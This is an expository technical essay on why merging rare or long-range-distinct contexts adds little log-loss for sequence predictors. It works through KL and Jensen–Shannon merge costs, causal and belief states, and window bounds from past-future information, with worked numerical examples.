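# Why rare and long-range distinctions between contexts cost little log-loss

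## Log-loss and the distinctions a perfect predictor makes

A sequence predictor reads a string of tokens, which may be words, letters or coin tosses, and before each new token it gives a probability to everything that could come next. Language models and many compression programs work this way. People usually score such a predictor by log-loss, which is averaged over all the tokens it reads, so rare mistakes hardly change the score. A predictor can therefore treat two different situations as one while barely raising its log-loss, provided that one of them is rare or that the difference between them takes a long time to show. This makes it hard to infer from a good score what a predictor contains. Even if a large network predicts text nearly as well as possible, it remains an open question how much of the structure behind the text it must have learned.

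### Scoring a forecast

The *context* is everything the predictor receives before the token it must predict. Given a context, the predictor assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The log-loss on the token that occurs is minus the logarithm of the probability the predictor gave it. With base-2 logarithms, log-loss is measured in bits, so it is 1 bit for a token given probability 1/2, 2 bits for one given probability 1/4, and infinite for one given probability zero. A predictor's overall log-loss is its average log-loss per token.

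Log-loss is also a code length, as *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) explains. A file coded with the predictor's probabilities takes that many bits per token, so better prediction means a smaller file. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, gives another reason to use log-loss. Up to rescaling, it is the only score that depends solely on the probability assigned to the token that occurred and that a forecaster can optimize on average only by reporting the true probabilities.

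One example is a coin whose bias depends only on the previous toss, so there are effectively two contexts. The coin lands heads with probability 0.9 after a head and 0.5 after a tail. In the long run, five in six tosses are heads, because the share of heads h satisfies h = 0.9h + 0.5(1 − h).

A predictor with the right probabilities gives heads a probability of 0.9 after a head. Its loss is 0.152 bits when the next toss is heads, which happens nine times in ten, and 3.322 bits when it is tails, for an average of 0.469. After a tail, the lowest possible average loss is 1 bit per toss. Weighting the two contexts by how often they occur gives 5/6 × 0.469 + 1/6 × 1 = 0.557 bits per toss. This is the coin's *entropy rate*, the lowest average log-loss any predictor can reach on a source when it sees the whole past. It is above zero because the coin is partly random. For this coin, seeing the previous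 toss is enough to reach the entropy rate. For other sources, the lowest achievable loss keeps falling toward the entropy rate as the predictor sees more of the past.

*Excess log-loss* is a predictor's average log-loss minus the entropy rate, and it is the only part of the loss that a better predictor could remove. To see what it consists of, fix one context. Let p be the true distribution over next tokens and q the predictor's. The average extra log-loss from predicting with q is the *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence):

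D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)], summed over next tokens x.

It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. In that one context the predictor's average log-loss is the entropy of p, which nobody can avoid, plus D(p‖q). Now average over contexts. The entropies average to the entropy rate, and what remains is

excess log-loss = Σ P(c) · D(p_c‖q_c), summed over contexts c,

where P(c) is the frequency of context c. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) states the same split, entropy plus divergence, for whole sequences at once. Aboulalaâ breaks the divergence down by context for a language model and its training corpus: fitting the model means fitting all its next-token predictions together, "weighted by the frequency of their contexts".

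Excess log-loss depends heavily on the weights, as two bad predictors of the coin show. One always gives heads probability 1/2, which is wrong only after a head. The divergence there is 0.531 bits, and five tosses in six follow a head, so the excess log-loss is 0.443 bits. The other always gives heads probability 0.9, which is wrong only after a tail. The divergence there is larger, at 0.737 bits, but only one toss in six follows a tail, so the excess log-loss is 0.123 bits. If only one toss in a thousand followed a tail, the same mistake would add less than a thousandth of a bit per toss.

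A context that never occurs has weight zero in the sum, so predictions there don't affect the log-loss. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) applies this to agents that plan with a learned predictor. If the predictor has zero excess log-loss, it must predict correctly in every context that occurs in training, but it could predict anything in the others.

A predictor can also lose bits in two ways, by failing to keep two contexts apart or by keeping them apart and still predicting badly. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, separates these with an example. Two equally common contexts give two possible next tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 in one case and 0.1 and 0.9 in the other, but the predictor's internal summary is the same for both. Its best prediction is then 50/50, with an excess log-loss of 0.531 bits (0.368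 nats, the unit Chedid uses). If its output stage gives 60/40 instead, the excess grows by another 0.029 bits. A better output stage could recover the 0.029 bits but not the 0.531, because the summary it works from doesn't distinguish the two contexts.

*Merging* two contexts means treating them as one and giving both the same prediction. The log-loss this adds depends on how often the contexts occur and how much their correct predictions differ. A *distinction* is a difference between two contexts that changes the correct prediction of some future token, not necessarily the next one.

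### Causal states

Computational mechanics, a theory of prediction, specifies exactly which distinctions a perfect predictor has to make when a source's statistics do not change over time. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000), in *Pattern Discovery and Computational Mechanics*, call two histories equivalent when they give the same probabilities for the entire future. Each class of equivalent histories is a *causal state*, and a perfect predictor has to distinguish only between these states. The coin has two, "last toss heads" and "last toss tails", because earlier tosses are irrelevant once the last one is known. Recent work such as *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) still starts from this definition.

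The causal states are the limit of a step-by-step process. The first step groups all histories that give the same distribution over the next token. The second splits any group whose members give different distributions over the next two tokens, the third does the same for the next three, and so on.

Predicting a source with few causal states can still require a long memory. Shalizi and Shalizi, in *Blind Construction of Optimal Nonlinear Recursive Predictors for Discrete Sequences*, use an example called the even process. In its first state, the process emits A or B with equal probability. It stays in that state after an A and moves to a second state after a B. In the second state it always emits another B and returns to the first, so the Bs come in runs of even length. There are again only two causal states, but to know which one applies, a predictor has to know whether the number of Bs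 since the last A is odd or even. If it is odd, the next symbol must be B. Runs can be of any length, so no fixed number of recent symbols is always enough to identify the state.

(The name should not mislead. Shalizi and Shalizi say it is unclear whether causal states are causal in any strong sense, and keep the term because the alternatives are more awkward.)

Shalizi and Crutchfield state three theorems about these classes, and a longer companion, *Computational Mechanics*, contains the proofs.

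- **Optimality.** Causal states predict as well as complete histories. For a future of any length, the uncertainty that remains once one knows the causal state equals the uncertainty that remains once one knows the whole past, and no other grouping of histories does better.
- **Minimality.** Among all groupings that predict this well, the causal states need the least memory. The measure of memory is the entropy of the current state, which comes to 0.650 bits for the coin and 0.918 for the even process.
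- **Uniqueness.** Any grouping that matches the causal states on both counts is the same grouping, except perhaps on a set of histories that has probability zero.

The causal states are the minimal optimal grouping of histories. If another grouping puts histories from two causal states into one class, that class's prediction is a mixture of two different distributions over futures. The entropy of such a mixture is higher than the average entropy of its parts, so the grouping leaves more uncertainty about the future than necessary and isn't optimal. Any other optimal grouping can therefore only split the causal states into finer pieces, which never takes less memory.

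The result applies to the hardest version of the task, predicting futures of every length. *Computational Mechanics* points out that if only the next ten tokens mattered, for example, we could merge causal states whose predictions differ only from the eleventh token on. The merged states would be simpler and predict those ten tokens equally well.

### Belief states

The definition of a causal state mentions only tokens. A second description is available when the source is a hidden Markov model, meaning that it moves at random among states no observer can see and emits a token at each move. The *belief state* is the set of probabilities that an ideal observer assigns to those hidden states after seeing the context. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, write the update as

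η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1),

where the row of numbers η is the current belief and the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ holds the probabilities of emitting token x while moving from each hidden state to each other one. The denominator is the probability of x, and dividing by it makes the new belief sum to one. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026) notes the property that matters most here: two histories with the same belief share every future.

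Contexts that lead to different belief states can still give the same probabilities for the next token. Shai and colleagues describe a source that emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. An observer who joins at an unknown point in the cycle and sees 01 knows that the random bit comes next. If the observer sees 10 instead, the next token is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. These are different belief states, but both give a 50% chance of a 0.

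If the next token is 0, the contexts 01 and 10 become 010 and 100. The token after 010 is certainly 0, and the token after 100 is certainly 1. A predictor that had merged 01 with 10 and kept only the merged state would have to guess between 0 and 1, losing a full bit on a token that a perfect predictor predicts with certainty.

A score that covers only the next token can still require distinctions about the far future, because each later token eventually becomes the next token. According to Shalizi and Shalizi, a summary of the past that is good enough for predicting the next token is good enough for predicting the whole future if it can be updated using only its old value and the new token. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, need not meet this second condition. They have access to their whole context at every step, so they could ignore a distinction at one token and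 compute it afresh later. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the implication for transformers is "much less obvious" than for networks that carry a running state, and they offer it as a hypothesis to test.

Causal states and belief states mostly coincide. Shai and colleagues remark that the recurrent belief states, those an observer keeps returning to in the long run, map onto the causal states. The 0, 1, random-bit source has three of them, one for each place in the cycle. An observer holds the half-and-half belief after 10 only temporarily, while still working out its place in the cycle. Usage of "belief state" varies a little. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) uses the term as Shai and colleagues do, while *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) applies it to any summary of the past that is sufficient for predicting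 the future.

### What exact optimality leaves open

The optimality theorem shows that no grouping of histories predicts better than the causal states. Minimality and uniqueness compare the causal states only with groupings that predict *exactly* as well as the complete history. Neither result covers a grouping that falls short by a thousandth of a bit per token, which may need far less memory. The minimality argument shows that merging two causal states makes some prediction worse, but not by how much. No real predictor meets the exact standard on a source as complicated as text, so strictly speaking minimality and uniqueness don't apply to any of the systems people most want to understand.

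Shalizi and Crutchfield described a series of compromises between a predictor with a single state, which ignores the past, and the full set of causal states. Each compromise is the smallest predictor possible for its level of accuracy. They called this series the "prediction frontier" and left its shape as an open problem. Shai and colleagues discuss the same trade-off between size and accuracy in neural networks. They write that language models "are not perfectly optimal", and that a full belief state for natural language would have more dimensions than the network has room for. If such a network represents belief states at all, it has to compress them, and the paper's experiments on sources with three to five hidden states could not show what the compression loses.

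Which distinctions can a predictor lose while its score stays close to the best? One answer is that a good predictor drops the distinctions that matter least for prediction, and so keeps a coarser version of the causal states. Another is that a predictor with a low average loss can still lack structure, including structure that matters a great deal in the rare situations that depend on it. The third is that the last small reductions in loss require the most understanding, so a predictor that achieves them must have captured the deeper structure of its source.

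## The cost of treating two contexts as one

All three answers depend on how much a predictor's log-loss increases when it treats two contexts as one. For one pair of contexts and one next token, this increase has an exact formula with a short derivation.

Suppose context a comes before a share f_a of all tokens and context b before a share f_b. Their true next-token distributions are p_a and p_b. If a predictor merges the two, giving both the prediction q, and predicts perfectly everywhere else, its excess log-loss is

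f_a D(p_a‖q) + f_b D(p_b‖q).

The predictor can still choose q, so the cost of the merge itself is the smallest value this sum can take.

### The best shared prediction

The obvious candidate is the average of the two distributions, weighted by frequency:

m = (f_a p_a + f_b p_b) / (f_a + f_b).

Someone who counted the tokens following either context, without recording which context it was, would arrive at m.

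To compare m with any other q, write log(p_a/q) as log(p_a/m) + log(m/q), and do the same for b. When the two divergences are added with their weights, the log(m/q) parts combine into one term, because f_a p_a + f_b p_b is just (f_a + f_b) m. The result is

f_a D(p_a‖q) + f_b D(p_b‖q) = f_a D(p_a‖m) + f_b D(p_b‖m) + (f_a + f_b) D(m‖q).

Only the last term depends on q, and it vanishes only when q equals m. So m is the unique best shared prediction, and

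merge cost = f_a D(p_a‖m) + f_b D(p_b‖m).

Briët and Harremoës (2008), in *Properties of Classical and Quantum Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, call the longer equation the compensation identity and apply it to data compression. In their setting, a sender switches between several sources, and a receiver has to compress the output without knowing which source is active. The receiver does best with a code designed for the average source. The merge cost is the extra code length this receiver needs compared with one who always knows the source.

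The coin whose bias depends on the previous toss shows both parts of the identity. Merging "after a head" with "after a tail" makes m the coin's overall share of heads, 5/6, and adds 0.093 bits per toss to the log-loss. The two bad predictors of this coin make the same merge, but their shared prediction q differs from m. Always giving heads probability 0.9 adds another 0.030 bits per toss, and always giving heads probability 1/2 adds another 0.350.

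Dividing the merge cost by f_a + f_b gives the weighted Jensen–Shannon divergence, which equals the entropy of m minus the weighted average of the entropies of p_a and p_b. People usually cite a 1991 paper by Lin for it, but Nielsen (2021), in *On a Variational Definition for the Jensen-Shannon Symmetrization of Distances*, points out that Sibson's 1969 "information radius" already included it. Slonim and Tishby, in *Agglomerative Information Bottleneck*, group words by topic using the same formula, in which the merge cost of two words is their combined frequency times this divergence.

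Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, treat the divergence as the information that one observation gives about which of two distributions produced it. Merging two contexts therefore increases log-loss by the average information that the next token gives about which context came before it. If the next token gives no such information, the merge adds no loss by this measure, even when the contexts lead to different tokens later.

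### When one context is rare

If a is much rarer than b, then m is almost the same as p_b, and the merged predictor treats a as if it were b. Setting q = p_b in the compensation identity makes the second divergence on the left vanish, which leaves

merge cost = f_a D(p_a‖p_b) − (f_a + f_b) D(m‖p_b).

The cost is thus never more than f_a D(p_a‖p_b). It is also not much less. The average m lies only a fraction f_a/(f_a + f_b) of the way from p_b to p_a, and KL divergence grows with the square of a small displacement. The correction therefore shrinks with the square of f_a, while the main term shrinks only with f_a itself. For a rare a,

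merge cost ≈ f_a D(p_a‖p_b).

*The Burbea-Rao and Bhattacharyya centroids* (2010) contains a proof of the same limit for a wider family of divergences.

When a is far rarer than b, the loss added by merging them barely depends on whether b comes before 1% of tokens or 50%. If a becomes ten times rarer, the merge adds a tenth as much loss, however badly the merged prediction fits a. Suppose the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes" with probability 0.9 after a and 0.1 after b. The divergence is 2.54 bits, which is a serious error each time a occurs. But if a comes before one token in a million, the error adds only 0.0000025 bits per token on average.

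### When the predictions barely differ

Now let the frequencies be anything and suppose that p_a and p_b are close. Write d(x) for the difference p_a(x) − p_b(x). Then p_a differs from m by d times b's share of the pair, and p_b differs from m by d times a's share, in the opposite direction. Expanding the logarithms for small d gives

merge cost ≈ [f_a f_b / (f_a + f_b)] · Σ d(x)² / (2 m(x) ln 2), summed over next tokens x.

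The extra log-loss from merging two contexts has no term proportional to d, the difference between their predictions, because both distributions sum to one and the differences cancel. The leading term is proportional to d², so halving d cuts the extra log-loss to about a quarter.

The sum divides by m(x), so a small absolute difference adds more log-loss when the probabilities are also small. For a yes-or-no question, the sum is d²/(2m(1 − m) ln 2), where m is now the shared probability of "yes". A gap of one percentage point adds about 13 times as much log-loss around m = 0.02 as it does around m = 0.5.

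The square also works as a guide for larger differences. In *Locality-Sensitive Hashing for f-Divergences and Kreĭn Kernels*, Chen, Esfandiari and colleagues (2019) prove that, for two equally common contexts, the weighted Jensen–Shannon divergence (measured with natural logarithms) is always between 0.69 and 1 times the squared Hellinger distance. The squared Hellinger distance is half the sum of the squared differences between the square roots of the probabilities. The range is wider when one context is much rarer than the other.

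### When a token can follow only one of the contexts

The approximation for rare contexts fails if some token can follow a but never b, because D(p_a‖p_b) is then infinite. The divergence can be infinite even when no outcome is impossible. Nielsen's example is the divergence of a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values fairly often, from a normal distribution, which hardly ever does.

The merge cost stays finite all the same, because m includes a share of p_a. Let r = f_a/(f_a + f_b) be a's share of the pair. For every token x, m(x) is at least r·p_a(x), so the ratio p_a(x)/m(x) is at most 1/r, and D(p_a‖m) is at most log₂(1/r). In the same way, D(p_b‖m) is at most log₂(1/(1 − r)). Weighting the two limits gives

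merge cost ≤ (f_a + f_b) · h(r), where h(r) = r log₂(1/r) + (1 − r) log₂(1/(1 − r)).

The function h is the binary entropy, which here measures the uncertainty about which of the two contexts occurred. Sahoo and Wong (1988), in *Generalized Jensen Difference Based on Entropy Functions*, prove the bound for any number of distributions. Their proof confirmed a conjecture, made on the basis of computer simulations, that for two distributions the divergence never exceeds 1 bit. Contexts with no possible next token in common reach the bound exactly. (A corollary in the paper rules this out unless one of the weights is 1, but two contexts that are certain to produce different tokens are a counterexample.)

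The bound also equals the amount of memory (state entropy) that the merge saves, so a merge never adds more bits of log-loss on the next token than it removes from memory. It usually adds far fewer. Merging the coin's two states saves 0.650 bits of memory and increases log-loss by 0.093 bits per toss.

With f_a = 0.0001 and f_b = 0.1, the bound is 0.00114 bits per token, whatever p_a and p_b are. If a is ten times rarer, the bound falls to 0.00015. It falls by a factor of 7.7 rather than ten because the surprise at each occurrence of a grows like log₂(1/r) as a becomes rarer.

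The cost of merging two contexts depends on which one has the extra possible outcome. Pensia and colleagues show this with a simple case in which an outcome has probability zero under one distribution and a small probability under the other. Suppose the small probability is 0.01 and one context accounts for one in ten thousand of the pair's occurrences.

- If the outcome is possible only in the rare context, merging costs 0.133 bits for each occurrence of that context.
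- If the outcome is possible only in the common context, merging costs 0.0145 bits for each occurrence of the rare one.

These two values lie almost exactly at the ends of the range that Chen and colleagues' theorem allows for such uneven weights. Missing a possibility that exists only in the rare context adds about nine times as much log-loss as allowing for one that doesn't exist there.

### A rare reversal and a common nudge

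These limits mean that a merge can add little log-loss because one context is rare or because the two contexts' predictions are close, and you can't tell which from the log-loss alone. Two merges with a yes-or-no next token illustrate this.

| | Rare reversal | Common nudge |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies of the two contexts | 0.0001 and 0.1 | 0.05 and 0.05 |
| True probability of "yes" | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.55 and 0.50 |
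| Best shared probability of "yes" | 0.101 | 0.525 |
| Merge cost in bits per token | 0.00025 | 0.00018 |

In the reversal, D(p_a‖m) is 2.526 bits and D(p_b‖m) is 0.000005 bits. Multiplying each by its context's frequency and adding the results gives a log-loss increase of 0.000253 bits per token. The rare-context approximation, 0.0001 × 2.536, is 0.2% too high. In the nudge, both divergences are about 0.0018 bits, and the two contexts together make up a tenth of all tokens, so log-loss increases by 0.000181 bits per token. The formula for small differences gives the same figure.

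Over a million tokens, merging the contexts adds 253 bits of log-loss in the reversal case and 181 in the nudge case. Nearly all of the 253 bits fall on the hundred tokens that follow *a*, at about 2.5 bits each, while the 181 bits are spread over 100,000 tokens. If *a* came before one token in 14,000 instead of one in 10,000, the two merges would add the same loss.

The consequences are very different for anyone who acts on the predictions. A predictor that keeps the reversed contexts apart guesses "yes" after a and is right nine times in ten. Once they are merged, it guesses "no" after a and is wrong nine times in ten. With the nudge, "yes" is always a best guess, because it is better than "no" in one context and as good in the other.

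The distinctions also differ in how many draws from one of the two contexts an observer needs to work out which context it is. In the reversal, the odds start at 1,000 to 1 against a, but each "yes" multiplies the odds in favor of a by nine, so four in a row make a the more likely explanation. For the nudge, Pensia and colleagues estimate the number of draws, up to a constant factor, as the initial uncertainty divided by the information in each draw. That is 1 bit divided by 0.0018, or roughly 550 draws.

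The near-tie also appears under squared error. Banerjee, Merugu and colleagues (2005) prove in *Clustering with Bregman Divergences* that the weighted mean is the best single stand-in for a set of points under a family of error measures that includes KL divergence and squared error. The best shared prediction is therefore still m when we score the probability of "yes" by squared error. Merging the contexts then adds 0.0000639 to the error for the reversal and 0.0000625 for the nudge. These are even closer than the log-loss figures.

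Clustering methods that use similar criteria involve the same trade-off. The merge cost in *Nonparametric Hierarchical Clustering of Functional Data* (2014) balances joining two clusters of similar size and shape against joining two very different clusters when one has a tiny weight.

### When merging stops being cheap

All these increases in log-loss are calculated for a merged predictor that uses the best shared prediction, m. Using another prediction q adds (f_a + f_b) D(m‖q), which has no upper limit.

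For example, suppose that a and b still have frequencies of 0.0001 and 0.1, and that a is always followed by a token t that never follows b. The average m gives t a probability of 1/1001. A predictor that uses m has a log-loss of about 10 bits each time t appears, and merging the contexts raises its average log-loss by 0.00114 bits per token. If a predictor instead gives t a probability of one in a billion, its log-loss is about 30 bits each time, and the average increase is 0.0030 bits per token. If it gives t a probability of zero, a single appearance of t makes its average log-loss infinite, no matter how long the text is or how good the other predictions are.

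So a predictor can ignore a rare context with little added log-loss only if it leaves some probability for what happens there. Copying p_b exactly fails to do this when p_b gives zero probability to something that can happen in the rare context. Neural language models normally avoid exact zeros because they compute probabilities with exponentials, but the probabilities can still be far too small.

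The extra log-loss from a series of merges is exactly the sum of the losses added at each step, if each is calculated from the classes that exist just before that merge. Once a predictor has merged contexts a and b, it has a single class with frequency f_a + f_b and prediction m, and the loss added by merging a third context c into this class depends on those new values. Losses calculated in advance for pairs of the original contexts therefore generally don't add up to the total.

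Merging several contexts can increase log-loss by much more than the sum of the increases from merging neighboring pairs. Take eleven contexts, each with frequency 0.01, in which the probability of "yes" rises from 0.25 to 0.75 in steps of 0.05. Merging any two neighbors adds about 0.00004 bits per token, and the increases for the ten neighboring pairs sum to 0.0004. Merging all eleven adds 0.0082, about twenty times as much, because it also combines contexts in which "yes" is unlikely with contexts in which it is likely.

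There is a limit to how fast the log-loss added by merging two contexts can grow as the contexts get further apart. Briët and Harremoës recall a theorem of Endres and Schindelin that the square root of the equal-weight Jensen–Shannon divergence is a true distance, so the distance between two distributions is never more than the sum of the steps along a path between them. If merging across each of ten steps added the same log-loss, merging just the two end contexts could add at most 10², or 100, times as much as one step. In the example, where the steps vary a little, merging the contexts at 0.25 and 0.75 adds 0.0038 bits, or about 95 times the average step.

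The sum of the pairwise costs can also be higher than the cost of merging all the contexts. Suppose three contexts have frequency 0.01 each, and "yes" has probability 0.9 in the first two and 0.1 in the third. Merging either of the first two with the third costs 0.0106 bits, so the two pairwise costs add up to 0.0212 bits. Merging all three costs only 0.0144 bits, because the first merge already moves the prediction for the third context from 0.1 to 0.5, and adding the remaining context then costs only another 0.0038 bits.

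For this reason, after each merge, Slonim and Tishby's method recalculates how much information would be lost by merging the new class with each of the others. Their results show how uneven these losses can be. They started with 5,765 distinct words and other strings from two online discussion groups on similar topics, and measured how much information the merged classes kept about which group a string came from. Going from 5,765 classes to 50 lost about 0.1% of that information, and going from 50 to 6 lost about another 10%. Merging lost more information when there were twenty discussion groups to tell apart. Reducing 5,148 strings to 515 classes kept 86% of the information, and reducing them to 50 kept about 70%.

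Still and Crutchfield (2007), in *Structure or Noise?*, found a similar pattern in a small artificial source that has infinitely many causal states. They measured how much the last five symbols reveal about the next two, for which six states are enough. The best model with four states loses 0.5% of this information. With three states the loss is 2%, with two it is 9%, and with one it is everything. (Their models can assign a history to several states with different probabilities, so the smaller models are not always simple merges of the larger ones.)

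For some sources, no merge keeps the loss small. In a source that repeats a fixed cycle, each state leads to a future that no other state can produce, so every merge reaches the entropy bound when we count the loss over the whole future. Still and Crutchfield call this the worst possible case for compression, because saving one bit of memory loses exactly one bit of information about what comes next.

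## The cost of ignoring the distant past

A predictor with a *window* of L tokens uses only the last L tokens, so it makes the same prediction in all contexts that end in the same L tokens. This merges an enormous number of contexts. For a realistic source, nobody could list all the merges and add up the extra log-loss from each, but a single property of the source limits the total for every window length.

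### Past-future information

This property is the *past-future information* E, also called excess entropy. It is the mutual information between a source's whole past and its whole future, so it measures how many bits of uncertainty about the future are removed by knowing the past. *Way More Than the Sum of Their Parts* (2025) describes E as the minimum that a good predictor must capture.

Let h_L be the lowest average log-loss that a predictor with a window of L tokens can reach, and let h be the entropy rate. The best such predictor has an excess log-loss of h_L − h. As with a merge of two contexts, this excess equals the average information that the next token gives about what the predictor ignored, which here is everything before the window.

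For a source whose statistics don't change over time, these gaps add up to E. Imagine an observer who has seen none of the past and reads the future one token at a time. The first token has an uncertainty of h_0 for this observer and h for someone who knows the whole past, so it gives h_0 − h bits of information about the past. The second token, read with the first in view, gives another h_1 − h bits, the third gives h_2 − h, and so on. Together these amounts must equal all the information that the future contains about the past:

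(h_0 − h) + (h_1 − h) + (h_2 − h) + … = E.

Crutchfield and Feldman (2001), in *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed*, call E the "cost of amnesia". An observer who loses track of the source and has to start again from the next token incurs E extra bits of loss in total while catching up. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, apply the same sum to neural networks that read a passage from its beginning. They trained small transformers on artificial sources, and during training the loss at each position fell toward the calculated h_L.

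A longer window can't make the best possible loss worse, because a predictor is free to ignore the additional token. The gaps therefore never increase with L. Each of the first L + 1 gaps is at least as large as h_L − h, and their sum is at most E, which gives

h_L − h ≤ E / (L + 1).

For the coin whose bias depends on the previous toss, only the first gap is above zero. That gap is 0.093 bits, the log-loss added by merging the coin's two states, so E is also 0.093 bits.

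The even process, in which Bs come in runs of even length, has an E of 0.918 bits. No fixed window is always enough for this source, because the window may contain only Bs, but a 20-symbol window does so only about one time in a thousand. The exact gap at that length is 0.00025 bits per symbol, compared with a bound of 0.044. Crutchfield and Feldman expect the gap to decline exponentially in this way for typical sources with finite E, although they know of no general proof.

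### The short-memory theorem

In *Prediction with a Short Memory* (2016), Sharan, Kakade and colleagues prove nearly the same bound, E/L, without assuming that the statistics of the source stay the same. E is then an average over time. Their proof cuts the sequence into blocks of L tokens. At every position in a block, a window of L tokens reaches back at least to the start of the block, so the window predictor does at least as well as an observer who began reading there with no knowledge of the past. That observer's total excess across the block is at most E, so the average per token is at most E/L.

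The idea behind the theorem is that a surprising token reveals something about the past. If a predictor with a short window does worse than one that knows the whole past, the next token must depend on something before the window. That token is then evidence about the earlier event, and it stays in the window for the next L predictions. The predictor can't keep making large errors of this kind, because there are only E bits to learn.

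For hidden Markov models, Sharan and colleagues also give a proof that follows this idea step by step. It compares an observer who knows the hidden state at the start of a window with another who knows only how likely each state is. Whenever their predictions differ, the next token raises the logarithm of the odds that the second observer gives to the true state, on average by at least half the square of the difference. Prolonged disagreement would make the second observer almost certain of the state, and the two would then agree. This version of the theorem holds for every hidden state at the start of the window except a set with very small total probability.

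In a source with n hidden states, E is at most log₂ n, because the past affects the future only through the current hidden state, and log₂ n bits are enough to specify that state. With 1,024 hidden states, E is at most 10 bits, so a window of 100 tokens keeps the average excess to at most 0.1 bits per token. Doubling the number of hidden states raises the bound on E by one bit, so even with a million hidden states, a window of 200 tokens is enough for the same accuracy.

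The bound doesn't depend on how far back the dependence reaches. Sharan and colleagues illustrate this with a source that cycles forever through n hidden states and emits a fixed bit at each. It never "mixes", meaning its current state never loses its influence on later ones. Anyone who knows its current state can predict the bit a billion steps ahead. Yet E is only log₂ n, and a predictor with a short window can infer the state from the last few bits.

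On some rings the predictor exactly meets the bound. One example is a ring of 1,024 bits on which every possible string of ten bits occurs exactly once (a de Bruijn sequence). After any nine bits, the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a predictor with a window of nine or fewer loses 1 bit per token. After ten bits, the next bit is certain. The first ten gaps are therefore 1 bit each and the rest are zero, so they sum to E, which is 10 bits. At a window of nine, the bound is 10/10 = 1 bit, which equals the gap.

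An observer may need a longer window to identify the position on one ring than on another with the same E. On a ring of 16 bits where every four-bit string occurs once, a window of four bits is enough. Crutchfield and Feldman study another 16-bit ring on which one string of 11 bits occurs in two places, so an observer can need 12 bits to be sure of the position. E is 4 bits in both cases, because E determines the sum of the gaps but not how they are spread over window lengths.

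E is also a poor guide to the memory that perfect prediction requires. The coin's causal states take 0.650 bits of memory, seven times its E. Sharan and colleagues point to cases in which a summary of everything relevant in the past must be exponentially longer than the mutual information between past and future. For such a source, a predictor with a small excess loss can use far less memory than a perfect one.

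### Why the window can't be much shorter

Sharan and colleagues also show that nobody can improve the theorem by more than a constant factor. For some sources with n hidden states, no predictor can bring its average excess below ε with a window shorter than a fixed multiple of (log n)/ε.

One of their hard cases is a noisy ring. Each hidden state has a preferred bit, chosen at random in advance, and emits it with a probability slightly above one half. Suppose there are 1,024 states and the probability is 0.6. Knowing the position on the ring then reduces the loss by only 0.029 bits per token, from 1 bit to 0.971, so each token gives at most 0.029 bits of information about the position on average. Finding the position takes 10 bits, so it needs at least 344 tokens. After 100 tokens, an observer is still missing at least 7 bits, which is equivalent to not knowing which of 128 equally likely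 positions is correct. About half of those positions prefer each bit, so the observer can predict the next bit little better than by guessing.

### Lasting influences and delayed effects

Ignoring long-range dependence can add little log-loss for two different reasons, which two artificial sources illustrate. Both sources consist of blocks of 1,000 tokens. Each block opens with a random bit, and the predictor knows where each block begins.

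- **Lasting influence.** The opening bit decides which of two coins produces the other 999 tokens. One coin lands heads nine times in ten and the other one time in ten.
- **Delayed effect.** The other tokens are fair coin tosses, except that the last token in the block repeats the opening bit.

The best predictor with a given window has the following excess log-loss, in bits per token.

| Window | Lasting influence | Delayed effect |
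|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.530 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.018 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.0011 | 0.001 |
| 20 | 0.000005 | 0.001 |
| 998 | almost 0 | 0.001 |
| 999 | 0 | 0 |

When the opening bit has a lasting influence, it affects every later token in the block. A predictor with no window loses 530 bits per block by not knowing it. But the last 20 tosses almost always show which coin is in use, so a predictor that sees only those loses about 0.005 bits per block. Similarly, a document's topic affects word choice throughout, so any recent paragraph tends to reveal it.

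Riechers and colleagues built a small version of this from two kinds of text, one about Mr. Dursley and one about Mr. Wonka. Their trained network's predictions of the name were uncertain at the first mention and confident at later ones. A predictor with a limited window needs only one earlier mention of the name in that window, and this mention can come long after the start of the text.

The delayed effect is different because nothing between the opening bit and its repetition hints at it. A window of 998 tokens is therefore no better than no window. But the predictor loses only 1 bit per block, on the last token, or 0.001 bits per token on average. The last token does reveal the opening bit, as the theorem's intuition suggests, but too late to be useful. For this window, the theorem's limit is 0.001001 bits per token, so the predictor does almost as badly as the theorem allows.

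In both sources, the past and the future of a block share at most 1 bit of information. With the lasting influence, an observer learns more than half of that bit from the first toss they see. With the delayed effect, they learn all of it at the end.

Ignoring a dependence can add substantial log-loss even when it is distant. In *Recursive memory for prediction and generation*, Feng and Meng (2026) study a stream in which every new bit is a noisy copy of the bit n places earlier. If the copy is right three times in four, seeing the earlier bit lowers a predictor's log-loss by 0.189 bits per token. Any window shorter than n contains only independent fair bits, so it gives no reduction. With n = 1,000, each of the last 1,000 bits will influence a later bit, and E is about 189 bits. A predictor with a 999-token window incurs the full 0.189 bits per token of extra loss, which is exactly what the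 bound permits. Forgetting the repeated bit in the 1,000-token block added little loss because only one token in a thousand depended on it.

### Contexts that agree on the next token

In the source with the delayed effect, a context that opened with 0 and one that opened with 1 can have the same next-token probabilities for 998 tokens in a row. They are in different causal states throughout, because the last token of the block will differ. Merging them adds no log-loss on those 998 tokens. Whether it adds log-loss on the last token depends on how the predictor stores the past.

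Recurrent neural networks compute each new state from the old one and the latest token. Feng and Meng state formally that if two histories lead to the same state, they still do after the same continuation is added to both. A recurrent predictor that drops the opening bit early in the block therefore can't recover it, and incurs a full bit of log-loss on the last token. To avoid this, it has to store the bit for almost a thousand tokens, during which the bit doesn't improve any prediction.

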